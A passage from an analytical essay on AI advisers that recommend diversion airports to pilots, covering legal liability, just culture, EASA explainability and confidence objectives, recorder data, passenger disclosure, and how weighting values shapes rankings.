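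Listing a pilot's action among the causes of an accident does not show that the pilot was at fault, because any trained person may have done the same with the same display. Investigators can also name ten contributing factors without ranking them. To convict, a criminal court must be sure that a particular defendant broke a particular duty and that this caused the harm. The judges in the Flight 447 case disagreed mainly about causation, since even the court that acquitted the companies thought they had made mistakes.

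Trials can make investigations harder. A captain who admits, "I just took the top one on the list," gives investigators information they can use to improve the program, but a prosecutor could treat the same words as a confession. ECA and IFALPA want rules that stop authorities from using pilots' operational data in criminal or administrative proceedings. A complete ban might also hurt pilots, because a record of what the program displayed could clear a captain. It would be better to protect candid statements strongly and let courts see recordings when they cannot decide the case fairly without them.

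### Just culture

Just culture is the principle that people in aviation should not be punished for honest errors, but that gross negligence and wilful violations should not be tolerated. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects pilots from punishment for actions, omissions and decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", whatever the outcome. An airline can still require more training after an honest error, as long as the training is not a disguised punishment.

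A common test for blame is whether another pilot with similar training would probably have done the same. This test works in favor of a pilot who followed bad AI advice. Most of the pilots who received recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment overlooked the traffic at Hanover, so an airline that punished one of them would be punishing a typical reaction to its own software. The airline should correct the display or the training, and thank the pilot for reporting the problem.

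The protection would not cover a captain who disregarded an obvious risk. One example is a captain who read and understood a warning that the runway was closed but went there anyway because the program ranked it first. Another is a captain who had switched off the warnings to save time.

A pilot who rejected good advice deserves the same treatment. Suppose the captain of the medical flight distrusts the program's hospital data, chooses the small airport, and damages the aircraft on its wet runway. If the captain compared the options and had a reason, this is an honest error even if the reason was wrong. Rejecting the advice out of dislike for the software would be poor judgement and would justify retraining, but it would be gross negligence only if the alternative was obviously dangerous.

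In practice, a pilot who followed the program would be in a stronger position after an accident than one who rejected it, because the first can cite what the screen showed, while the second has left a record of ignoring a correct warning. The airline should therefore establish what each pilot knew at the time before considering what happened next.

Just culture binds airlines and aviation authorities more than prosecutors, because the EU regulation leaves national criminal law in place. French law gives individuals some protection. A company can be guilty of manslaughter if its ordinary negligence indirectly caused a death, but an individual who indirectly caused one must have committed a more serious fault. However, a captain who lands the aircraft may count as a direct cause, while the engineer who left unusual winds out of the tests would be an indirect one. An ordinary mistake could therefore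 make the captain guilty of manslaughter but not the engineer.

### Who pays the passengers

On most international flights, passengers claim compensation from the airline under the Montreal Convention of 1999. The airline is liable if an accident on board, or during boarding or disembarking, killed or injured a passenger. For proven losses of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR) per passenger, it cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. The SDR is a unit based on several currencies. This threshold, in force since 28 December 2024, is worth a little over $200,000.

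Compensation has no upper limit, but the airline can avoid paying the part above the threshold by proving that neither it nor its staff or agents were negligent, or that a third party alone was at fault. It can also reduce a payment if the passenger's carelessness contributed to the injury. After paying, it may try to recover the money from others, including the manufacturer.

EU airlines must make an advance payment of at least 16,000 SDR after a death. DW reports that Air France paid €17,500 per victim in 2009, which was worth about the same and was probably this advance. Such a payment is neither an admission of liability nor the final settlement.

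Passengers can also sue the manufacturer under product liability law. In the United States this is mainly state law, and families often have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and did not try to blame the pilots.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under it. Under the new directive, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

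Proving a defect in a neural network could be very difficult without the manufacturer's records. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

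A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It generally cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within the manufacturer's control.

### The valley landing in law

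Suppose the valley landing, in which the diversion program underrated the risk of turbulence and nine passengers were injured, happened on an EU airline's international flight in 2028. The manufacturer had first sold the program in 2027.

The passengers first have to show that there was an "accident". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a hard landing is not an accident if the crew followed procedures and stayed within the aircraft's limits, even if a passenger found it alarming. If the turbulence forced this aircraft down harder than its limits allow, the landing should count as an accident.

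One passenger has a broken wrist and losses of 20,000 SDR, which the airline must pay in full. Another passenger can no longer work and has losses of 600,000 SDR. The airline must pay the first 151,880 SDR of those losses. It can avoid paying the remaining 448,120 SDR only if it proves that it and its crew took reasonable care, or that the manufacturer alone was at fault.

The airline's chances depend on what it knew. If this was the first sign of trouble, it might succeed. If three crews had reported rough landings after following the program into the valley and nobody had acted, it would probably fail. That inaction would resemble Air France's failure to learn from the icing incidents before Flight 447. A lawyer could also argue that the manufacturer acted as the airline's agent by helping to choose airports, so the manufacturer's negligence would count against the airline. Courts have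 not yet settled that question for AI advisers.

If the airline proves its defence, the passenger can still claim the remaining 448,120 SDR from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would probably reply that the program only advises and that the captain made the decision. That reply is weak here because the captain could not check the turbulence estimate. The defence that the defect was undiscoverable also looks weak, since meteorologists have long known that wind across a ridge can cause dangerous turbulence. Showing that its own engineers hadn't thought of this would not be enough to protect the manufacturer.

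If the crew had also overlooked a pilot's radio report of severe turbulence in the valley, the airline would have great difficulty proving that its staff were careful. The manufacturer would still be liable to the passengers if its program was defective, because under the new directive another party's mistake does not reduce what it owes them. Blaming the captain could still help the manufacturer persuade a court that the program was safe enough for a competent crew, or shift more of the cost to the airline.

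The captain would almost certainly pay nothing. Passengers normally sue companies, and the Montreal Convention gives employees acting in the course of their work the same defences and limits as the airline. But the captain could still lose their licence and reputation, which insurance cannot restore. If the airline dismissed the captain to show that it had dealt with the problem, the passengers would receive no more money, and the program would still recommend the valley airport in the same wind.

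## What pilots, investigators and passengers need to be told

Before the captain chose the valley airport, it would have helped to see a warning that the model was trained on very few landings in such a wind. After the accident, the captain needs proof of what the program displayed, and the injured passengers need to learn that a program was involved. People call all of this "transparency", but a system can provide some of it without the rest.

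### Four kinds of transparency

Information about a system's *purpose and limits* describes what it is for, where its maker has tested it and what it leaves out. An *explanation* gives the reasons for a single output, such as ranking the city airport above the small one. *Stated confidence* estimates how likely that output is to be right. A *record* preserves what the system received and displayed so that people can examine it later.

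| Kind | Who needs it | When | In the valley landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Pilots, dispatchers, the airline and the regulator, and passengers in outline | Before the system enters service, and in training | The training data include few landings in this wind |
| Explanation | The crew | While they choose an airport, with more on request | The valley is 12 minutes closer, and the model expects little turbulence there |
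| Stated confidence | The crew | Alongside the recommendation | Low, because the wind is unusual |
| Record | Investigators, the airline and the manufacturer | After the flight | The wind data, the ranking and the screen the crew saw |

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for giving users understandable and timely information, during the task, about how a system reached its result. It treats this separately from the explainability engineers and investigators need. A captain may have only a minute to read the screen, while an engineer may spend weeks testing how a model responds to wind from every direction.

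### EASA's objectives for explanations

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19, for companies that want approval for an AI system. They are non-binding guidance, but EASA's first regulatory proposal also covers explainability, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

Under EXP-10, the company works out how much explanation each output needs. A ranking of airports needs more than a suggested radio frequency, which needs little because the pilot can compare it with the chart.

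*Understandability* (EXP-11) means that the explanation is clear and unambiguous. "150 metres of runway to spare" meets this objective better than "runway score 0.62".

*Relevance* (EXP-12) means that pilots can use the explanation to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests it might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the factors it used in this case, any trade-off between safety and cost, and its data sources. Sources matter partly because two pilots may be relying on different weather data without realising it.

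The *level of detail* (EXP-13 and EXP-14) should suit the task, the situation, and the pilot's expertise and general trust in the system. A crew in quiet cruise can read more than a crew with a failed engine. Pilots should be able to adjust the level if the system allows customisation. EASA observes that pilots who trust a system may accept less detail. That is probably true, but designers should be careful about giving them less, because a pilot who trusts the system too much most needs a reason to doubt it. Warnings about the system's limits should stay on the screen at every level of detail.

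*Timing* (EXP-15 and EXP-16) covers when pilots receive explanations, starting with training before the flight. EASA calls what they learn in training "latent explainability". For example, a pilot who knows how the program treats wet runways can often work out the reason for a ranking. During the flight, the crew should be told before the system takes an action that will affect the flight. EASA's example is lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. In an urgent emergency, the explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Pilots should also be able to ask for further explanation.

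The concept paper covers *validity* (EXP-17) in one sentence and suggests no way to achieve it, although validity may be the hardest objective to meet. A valid explanation names the factors that actually produced the ranking. A program could cite the dry runway because pilots find that convincing, even though the ranking depended mostly on flying time. Engineers can test for this by changing the runway from dry to wet and checking whether the ranking changes as the explanation implies.

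Under the last two objectives, pilots need procedures for when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions (EXP-18) and warnings of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on them (EXP-19).

### How the need grows with the level of AI

EASA asks for no special explanations at Level 1A, where the existing rules for flight-deck design apply. At Level 1B, where EASA's example is an assistant that offers the best diversion option, the explanation has to help the pilot decide. A Level 2A system must also report what it is doing, for instance that it has planned the route to the airport the captain picked. At Level 2B, the pilot and the system have to be able to negotiate. If the system has started a turn towards the city airport, the captain needs to learn why early enough to stop it, and needs a way to tell the system that the patient is getting worse.

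A pilot can ignore unexplained advice from a Level 1B system and lose little except time, but a Level 2B system may start turning the aircraft before the pilot knows why.

The exemption for Level 1A looks too broad. A display that only colours a wet runway red could plausibly count as 1A, yet that colouring made some of the pilots in Zhang's study examine Hanover more closely. Colours that influence the choice of airport also need an explanation.

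### A bad and a good explanation

Suppose the program on the medical flight ranks the city airport first. A bad explanation might read:

> City airport recommended. Our AI has analysed two million flights to find the optimal choice for your situation. Confidence: 94%.

A good one might read:

> The city airport is 40 minutes away, with a dry runway, 1,100 m to spare and a heart unit nearby that is open now. The small airport is 20 minutes away, with a wet runway, 150 m to spare and no heart unit nearby. The small airport ranks first if you set a flying-time limit below 40 minutes. The ranking does not consider the patient's condition, ambulance times or other diverting aircraft. It uses weather from 14:10, runway notices from 13:55 and a hospital list that is three weeks old.

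The bad version could accompany any airport recommendation, right or wrong. It doesn't mention the alternative, and a captain can't tell what the 94% refers to.

The good version gives the crew several things to check without explaining how the algorithm works. The doctor on board may think the patient cannot wait 40 minutes. The dispatcher can phone the hospital, since the list is old. A captain who still chooses the city airport can later explain why it was better than the small one, not only that the program recommended it. The first officer could read the text aloud in about half a minute, but with a fire on board the crew would have to rely on the first two lines.

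### What pilots ask for

Pilots seem to want this kind of information more than an account of the algorithm. In the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what exactly the aid took into account. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport, four how it weighted the criteria, and four why it had highlighted something. The pilots raised most of these questions while using the aid.

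They asked whether the flying time includes the approach, whether the stopping margin allows for the technical failure, and whether the fuel figure includes the final reserve, which a crew should not plan to use. Suppose the screen shows 2,400 kg of fuel left on arrival and the aircraft burns 40 kg a minute while circling. The crew could wait an hour for a storm to pass if all of that fuel were available, but only about 32 minutes if the figure includes a final reserve of 1,100 kg. A captain who misread the label could make a dangerous decision even if the ranking was perfect.

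Seven airline pilots interviewed at DLR wanted to understand the criteria behind an AI's evaluation and to know how recent its data were.

In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested the effect of explanations at DLR. Eighteen Airbus pilots, most of them first officers, each flew two simulated flights to Munich with an advisory system that sent messages about conditions ahead. On one flight the crosswind rose above the airline's limit, and on the other snow threatened to close both runways. The AI did not exist yet, so Ternus wrote the system's outputs by hand with help from experts. Nine pilots could open two extra pages, which showed the data source and confidence level for each message and the details behind each airport's rating. The other nine, matched to the first group by age and attitude to AI, used the system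 without these pages.

The extra pages made no significant difference to trust, except on one question. After the second flight, pilots with the pages agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately. Their average answer was 3.78, compared with 2.67 in the other group, on a scale where 4 meant agreement. Ternus's questionnaires contained dozens of questions about trust, so a single difference could be due to chance.

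The pilots still wanted explanations, and in each group seven of the nine preferred more detail than they had. In interviews, every pilot who had seen the data sources valued them, and pilots asked for timestamps, especially on weather reports. They were less sure about the confidence scale, and several thought they would need experience with the system before they could interpret it. Several pilots forgot that they could tap a message for details and did so only after a reminder. Some pilots will probably miss an important limit if they have to tap to see it.

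Ternus measured how pilots felt about the adviser but did not test whether the explanations helped them notice bad advice. Ternus's 2026 comparison of displays came closer to testing this, because it looked at how well pilots judged their own trust.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations can also make overreliance worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people, including some experts in the field, to trust an AI blindly. Another study found that explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions, but it is doubtful that those conditions often hold in real work. The underlying problem seems to be that people do not think much about the information, so they may treat an explanation mainly as a sign that the system is competent.

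An explanation helps a captain catch mistakes only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the program's first choice is wrong in 10% of cases. If the same reassuring text accompanies every ranking, the chance that the first choice is wrong is still 10% after the captain reads the text, even if the captain feels more confident.

Suppose instead that the display warns of old or unusual data in 60% of the cases where the program is wrong and 5% of those where it is right. The warning appears in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105 of all cases. The program is wrong in 0.06/0.105, or about 57%, of the cases with a warning and about 4% of those without one. Such a warning gives the captain a good reason to check some recommendations and not others.

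The reassuring text would increase pilots' trust just as much when the program was wrong, which is a reason not to use it even if the program has a better record than the pilots. ECA and IFALPA argue that trust should result from transparency, certification and training, and that fostering it as a branding exercise would make AI less safe. EASA often discusses explanations as a way to build trust. It accepts that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not do so, but such a warning may be the most useful explanation a pilot ever receives.

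The pilots' associations also consider "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. A strict rule has some appeal because it is hard to guarantee that an explanation of a model is valid when its own engineers cannot read the model. But pilots may not understand a readable formula either, as Zhang's hand-tuned aid showed, and an opaque model might be accurate enough to prevent more accidents. A manufacturer that chooses an opaque model should at least have to show that a simpler one performs clearly worse.

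### When a confidence figure helps

EASA wants AI systems to show how confident they are in their outputs, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04). According to Zhang and colleagues, experiments have repeatedly shown that such figures help people decide when to rely on an AI. But this works only if the figures are well calibrated, so that the program is right about 90% of the time when it shows 90%. Good calibration is often difficult, and a model can show high confidence when it is wrong.

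A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still mislead a pilot. Suppose a program shows 90% confidence in each of 1,000 recommendations. It is right in 855 of the 900 cases with ordinary winds and 45 of the 100 with unusual winds, so it is right 90% of the time overall. But in unusual winds the captain still sees 90%, although the program is right only 45% of the time.

EASA addresses this by having the system also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which its maker guarantees its performance (EXP-05). It should check both the range of the inputs and their distribution. Before the valley landing, the wind's speed and direction might each have been within the range of the training data, while the combination was almost absent from it. Only a check on the combination could then have triggered a warning. The crew's procedure after such a warning might be to ignore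 the ranking and compare the airports themselves.

The meaning of a confidence figure is also unclear, because most diversions have no single right answer. "90% confident" might mean that the aircraft will land safely, that most captains would choose the same airport, or that no other airport would have been better. Nobody can check the last of these after an ordinary flight, which makes proper calibration impossible. A manufacturer would do better to state the chance of something observable, such as visibility at the airport still being above the landing limit when the aircraft arrives.

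### What the recorder should keep

Under EXP-09, a manufacturer should provide the means to record what EASA considers necessary to explain, after a flight, how the system behaved and how the crew interacted with it. The recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system is operating. EASA describes three uses for the data:

- The airline monitors whether its crews are using the system safely. It could do this through flight data monitoring, the programme in which airlines routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights.
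- The manufacturer looks for changes in performance, for instance because conditions have drifted away from those it assumed.
- Safety investigators reconstruct the events before an accident or serious incident.

Only investigators need a crash-protected recorder. The recorded data should show the order of the system's inputs and outputs, any unexpected behaviour, and any point where cooperation between the crew and the system broke down. EASA accepts that this may require recordings of the crew's voices or images of what they did at their workstation. The recorder has to keep its data for a long time without power, and investigators need tools to make the data readable.

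After the valley landing, investigators would need the wind data the program received, the version of the model, the full ranking and any warnings. They would also want to know whether the crew opened the details page. ECA and IFALPA add that people must be able to reliably reconstruct what an operator saw at any time. The safest way to do that is to save the screen itself. Running the program again may produce different text from what the captain read if the manufacturer has updated the software since the accident, or if a language model writes a new explanation each time.

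The same data could prevent accidents. If eight out of ten crews rejected the valley airport when the program ranked it first, the airline would have a strong reason to ask them why. A single crew would be unlikely to see that pattern.

### Pilots' worries about surveillance

An airline could also use these data, less helpfully, to calculate how often each captain follows the program's advice. A captain with a low rate might start accepting recommendations to avoid a conversation with a manager. The airline can look for bad advice by comparing airports and weather conditions, so it rarely needs the captains' names.

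ECA and IFALPA point out that pilots agreed to flight data monitoring on the understanding that airlines would use it only for safety and keep it confidential. They want any further use, such as training an AI model, to require the collective consent of the people who produced the data, and they want those people compensated if the resulting product has commercial value. They oppose manufacturers pooling pilots' data for profit.

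The demand for consent is fair when a company wants to build a new product. It is less convincing for accident records, because investigators need a recording of every flight, including those whose pilots would have refused. Payment is reasonable to negotiate but has little to do with safety.

Monitoring pilots' bodies raises a more serious privacy problem. An eye tracker might help investigators by showing whether the captain looked at a warning before choosing the valley airport, but it could not show whether the captain understood it. Monitoring might also reveal fatigue or illness that the pilot has not disclosed. ECA and IFALPA want such monitoring to be voluntary and not used for surveillance, punishment or profit.

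The EU AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. This rule could cover a system that monitors pilots, depending on how the system works. But telling pilots about it does not give them a choice, particularly if they would lose their job for refusing. An airline that wants to use eye tracking should therefore have to show that eye tracking prevents accidents that ordinary recordings would not.

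### What passengers are owed

EASA describes transparency as information for users, organisations and authorities, which leaves out passengers. It does ask authorities to consider public confidence, but the views it has gathered on the ethics of AI came from aviation professionals.

European law may not fill the gap. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026*. A passenger who rebooks through an airline's chatbot is interacting with AI, but one on a diverted flight is not, at least in the ordinary sense, because only the crew uses the adviser.

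The main argument for telling passengers about the AI program is that they bear the risk. They cannot inspect the program, question the captain during the flight or get off, so they depend on other people to have done their work properly. Passengers who do not know the program exists cannot ask whether anyone tested it. If they first learn of it from a newspaper after a crash, they may reasonably suspect the airline had something to hide.

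The arguments against telling passengers about AI's role are mostly practical. Airlines do not announce which autopilot or weather radar they use, and few passengers could judge the information. An announcement that "AI recommended this airport" might frighten people already anxious about a diversion, and it could mislead them into thinking that no human made the decision. Some passengers, such as someone with a sick relative at the destination, could not easily choose another airline even if they were told.

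These are good reasons not to mention the program during a diversion. Passengers on the medical flight need to know that someone is ill, where they are landing and what will happen next. But these reasons do not justify secrecy at other times. An airline could publish a page explaining which decisions its AI systems advise on, who makes the final choice and how the regulator oversees the system. Most passengers would not read it, but journalists, researchers and passengers' groups would, and they could ask questions on everyone else's behalf.

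People who were harmed are owed much more. The nine injured passengers should be told, without having to sue, that a program ranked the valley airport first, what the crew could and could not have known, and what the manufacturer has changed since. The airline may need to wait for the investigators before explaining the cause, but it can disclose at once that the crew used the program.

The case for telling passengers beforehand would be far stronger if no pilot were involved. According to EASA's 2024 paper, fully autonomous flights need no operational explanations because they have no user. But passengers on those flights would have no captain to rely on if the program chose badly, and the airline should tell them this before they buy a ticket.

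## Value judgements built into recommendations

A ranking of airports combines the patient's chances, the risk to everyone else, the airline's costs and the passengers' inconvenience into one order. No measurement can settle how much each should count, so even a complete explanation of the ranking cannot show that it is right.

NASA's diversion program, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, builds value judgements into its recommendations through weights, which set how much each factor counts. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a version for ground staff in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. The operator selects the type of event, and the program applies the weights its designers chose for that type. In a medical emergency, flying time and the distance from the airport to a hospital count most. In one example, the program ranked Cheyenne first because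 a trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport, although Denver was closer to the aircraft. An operator who cared more about landing soon could change the weights and run the search again.

Part of that choice is factual. The flight and the ambulance ride both take time, so a program could add the minutes without weighting them. If Denver required 15 minutes in the air and 25 on the road, and Cheyenne required 25 and 8, the patient would reach hospital seven minutes sooner via Cheyenne. Comparing quantities that have no common unit, such as those seven minutes and a harder landing for 150 other people, requires a value judgement.

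### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Machine ethics studies how computers could reason about right and wrong. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of machine. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that helps its owner arrive on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples include cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft. An *explicit ethical agent* applies ethical principles to different situations and works out what to do when those principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness and free will, as normal adults do.

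A diversion program with fixed weights is an implicit ethical agent at most. Its designers decided how much a patient's time counts, and the program only multiplies and adds. Explicit ethical agents exist in research, including some for uncrewed aircraft. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that these are not full moral agents either, so their developers and users must make sure the reasoning is ethical. The people who choose a diversion program's weights have the same duty, although they may think of the job as ordinary engineering.

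### How the weights change the recommendation

Suppose a passenger is ill and two airports both have long, dry runways. Airport A is 20 minutes away and airport B is 40. The program scores each airport from 0 to 1 on three factors:

| | Speed | Medical care | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Airport B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Convenience covers hotels, onward flights and the airline's own costs. With weights of 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for medical care and 0.1 for convenience, the totals are

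A: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80
B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71

and the program recommends A. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A falls to 0.64, B rises to 0.75, and the program recommends B. The patient, the airports and the weather are exactly the same. If the weight for medical care stays at 0.3, the recommendation changes as soon as convenience counts for more than 0.19.

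The effect of a weight of 0.3 is easier to judge in minutes. The 20 extra minutes to B lower its speed score by 0.4 points, so at that rate a full point equals 50 minutes. Under the first set of weights, a full point of convenience counts as much as one sixth of a point of speed, or about 8 minutes of the patient's time. Under the second, it counts as much as three quarters of a point, or about 38 minutes. A manager who would approve "0.3 for convenience" might refuse to sign a document saying that a sick passenger may wait 38 minutes longer so that everyone else can have the most convenient airport.

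The scores contain judgements too. If a doctor thought a 40-minute flight was much worse for this patient and scored B's speed at 0.2, B's total under the second set of weights would drop to 0.59, and A would rank first again. The aid that Zhang and colleagues tested deducted more for missing a criterion than it added for exceeding one, a cautious choice that a designer had to make.

### Fixed limits and trade-offs

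A weighted sum lets a good score on one factor make up for a bad score on another. Suppose airport C scores 1.0 for speed and 0.9 for both medical care and convenience, but its runway is too short for the aircraft. If runway length has a weight of 0.1 and the first set of weights is reduced to make room for it, C gets 0.86 and A gets 0.82, so the program would recommend C even though the aircraft cannot stop on its runway.

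The usual remedy is to treat some requirements as limits. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends first removing the options that break a limit, then weighing trade-offs among the rest. Legality and severe safety risks would be limits, while style and convenience would be preferences. A diversion program built this way would remove C before scoring anything, however convenient C was.

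Limits can also be too rigid. An airline might reasonably set its program never to recommend a landing above the aircraft's normal maximum landing weight. If a fire broke out soon after take-off, with the tanks almost full, landing at any airport within reach would break the limit, so the program would have nothing to recommend. The captain could still use emergency powers to land.

One approach is to rank the rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a system for uncrewed aircraft. A planner supplies possible plans, each labelled with any collision it would cause or rule of the air it would break, and ETHAN orders them by how serious those violations are. Its developers used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to verify that ETHAN chose a plan that broke a principle only when all other options were worse. If there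 were a fire on board, a similar program could rank an overweight landing above staying in the air.

A strict ranking of rules that puts minimising danger first would send 180 people to a remote airfield to reduce the chance of an accident from 1.01 to 1.00 in a million. Most people would accept the extra risk, and airlines accept similar risks every day. Limits work better when they define what is safe enough and the weights are used to choose among the options that qualify, but somebody still has to decide where to set those limits.

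People can also approve a rule without seeing what it implies. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose software followed the principle of double effect, under which a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. The designers gave switching on the lights a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and gave people's safety +10. In a fire at night, the software had to turn on the lights so that people could see to leave. That made a bad effect the means to a good one, so the software ruled out the evacuation. Each value looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a system's values. They also recommend checking particular cases, for example that the house attempts an evacuation in every fire, day or night. An airline could similarly check that its program always offers at least one airport when there is a fire on board.

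### Who should set the weights

The manufacturer normally sets the first weights, because the program cannot rank anything without them. Its engineers know how the scores behave, but they may know little about the airline's routes, and their customers are airlines, not patients. An airline that keeps the default weights accepts the manufacturer's values, possibly without discussing them.

The airline can reasonably set some of the weights, since cost and convenience are legitimate concerns when nobody is in danger. *A Diversion Decision, Two Ways*, a post on the aviation blog sayflight, describes a crew whose checklist calls for landing as soon as practical. The pilot proposes Oakland, a familiar airport with repair services, and the dispatcher agrees. The aircraft lands safely, but the first repair firm to respond is not on the operator's approved list, and the maintenance staff spend two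 hours looking for another. A program with data on approved repair firms would have helped without reducing safety.

An airline's interest in cost and convenience becomes commercial pressure when it competes with a passenger's life. A captain can refuse when a manager calls the aircraft to ask for a cheaper airport. But if the manager instead raises the weight the AI gives to convenience from 0.1 to 0.3, the change influences every later diversion in the fleet, and the captains may never learn of it.

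Pilots already consider the company's wishes. When Hamburg closed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most pilots found their own options, mainly by asking which airports the company preferred or by looking for familiar ones. One pilot wanted the program to use only hard facts such as wind and fuel and leave "soft factors" like these to the crew. Another wanted nearly the opposite, a program that could assess when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit. For commercial factors, the first pilot's approach is better. If the company's preferred airport appears in its own column, outside the score, the captain can take it into account and knows whose preference it is.

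A regulator does not pay the hotel bills after a diversion, and it can represent passengers, who otherwise have no say in the weights. So it is well placed to set limits and to keep costs out of the ranking when someone's life is at risk, except to decide between airports that are otherwise nearly equal. It could not realistically choose weights for every route and aircraft.

Captains know the most about the flight, but an emergency is a bad time to decide how much weight each value should get. If each captain chose the weights, two passengers with the same illness might get different treatment depending on who was flying. It would be better for the regulator to set the limits and for the airline to choose the remaining weights in advance, with pilots and doctors, and record its reasons. The manufacturer should test which small changes in the weights reverse a recommendation. The captain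 should be able to overrule the recommendation.

### Whether pilots should see and change the weights

In the study by Brandt and colleagues, four dispatchers and two pilots tried NASA's program once with the weights visible and adjustable and once without. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated the weights 8.3 for usefulness in choosing an airport. Their confidence in their own choices averaged 7.8 with the new features and 6.3 without them. Those features also included electronic checklists and a table of factors, so the weights may not explain the difference. The ratings also do not establish that the choices were better. The participants were still reluctant to let the program make diversion decisions for them.

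Captains should be able to see the weights, because they have to answer for a choice that the weights influenced. But a captain with a sick passenger will not work out what a weight of 0.3 means in minutes. A more useful display would show a second ranking, calculated without convenience, next to the first. In the example, removing convenience and scaling up the other two weights gives A 0.87 and B 0.70 under the first set of weights, and A 0.83 and B 0.73 under the second. A captain who saw B first in one list and A first in the other would know immediately that convenience had made the difference.

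Letting pilots edit the weights is riskier because they may adjust them until their favourite airport comes first, as some of Zhang's pilots did with the criteria. Several pilots suggested a better order, in which the crew state their criteria before seeing any recommendation. The program could then point out any they had forgotten. In an urgent emergency, choosing between two or three settings that the airline had already tested would be quicker and safer than moving sliders.

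### Pilots, lay people and a small language model

A language model produces text by predicting likely words. An adviser built on one, such as *LeRAAT*, could recommend an airport without having a list that shows pilots how much weight each factor gets. People would have to infer its priorities from its answers.

In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (2025), De Morais, Giollo and colleagues put six written scenarios to 36 professional pilots, 36 people who had never flown an aircraft, and one AI system. The system used one small language model, Phi-3-Mini, to produce answers and another, Zephyr-7B, to rate them. The researchers had further trained both models on aviation texts and accident reports.

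Three scenarios were operational: whether to switch off the weather radar, whether to carry on despite a risk of serious failure, and whether to stay on course through a storm. The ethical dilemma was whether a rescue crew should return with the 20 people already on board or try to save 30 more, with a 50% chance of losing everyone. The last two scenarios tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses or as gains. People tend to gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths, but prefer the certain option when they are described as lives saved.

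| Scenario | Risky choice | Pilots | Lay people | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather radar | Switch it off | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Serious failure | Carry on | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Storm | Stay on course | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Rescue | Try to save 30 more | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Certain deaths | Gamble to reduce them | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Certain rescues | Gamble to save more | 43% | 47% | 0% |

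De Morais and colleagues conclude that pilots follow a duty of care to the people already on board, while the AI system is utilitarian, meaning that it aims for the best total outcome. The system's answer in the rescue scenario fits this, because going back for the others saves an average of 25 people (half of 50) instead of 20. But the system also chose to switch off the weather radar, which benefits nobody. It picked the risky option in five of the six scenarios, so it may simply have tended to pick risky answers, with no moral theory behind them.

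The statistics are also weaker than they look. De Morais and colleagues say they describe the single AI system without statistical testing, but they also report significant differences between it and the pilots, with adjusted p-values below 0.005 in the operational scenarios. Comparing one answer with 36 cannot give a p-value below 1/37, or about 0.027. Some of the percentages, such as 43% of the pilots, are impossible if all 36 answered, so some probably skipped questions. The scenarios came from a single incident, and the researchers do not report rewording the questions. Pilots also lose nothing by choosing the safe option in a questionnaire, whereas turning back from a storm on a real flight takes time and fuel.

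The study is a useful warning that a model trained on aviation texts can still give terrible advice. Its findings are very weak evidence about AI in general, because Phi-3-Mini was tiny even by 2025 standards.

### Studies of stronger models

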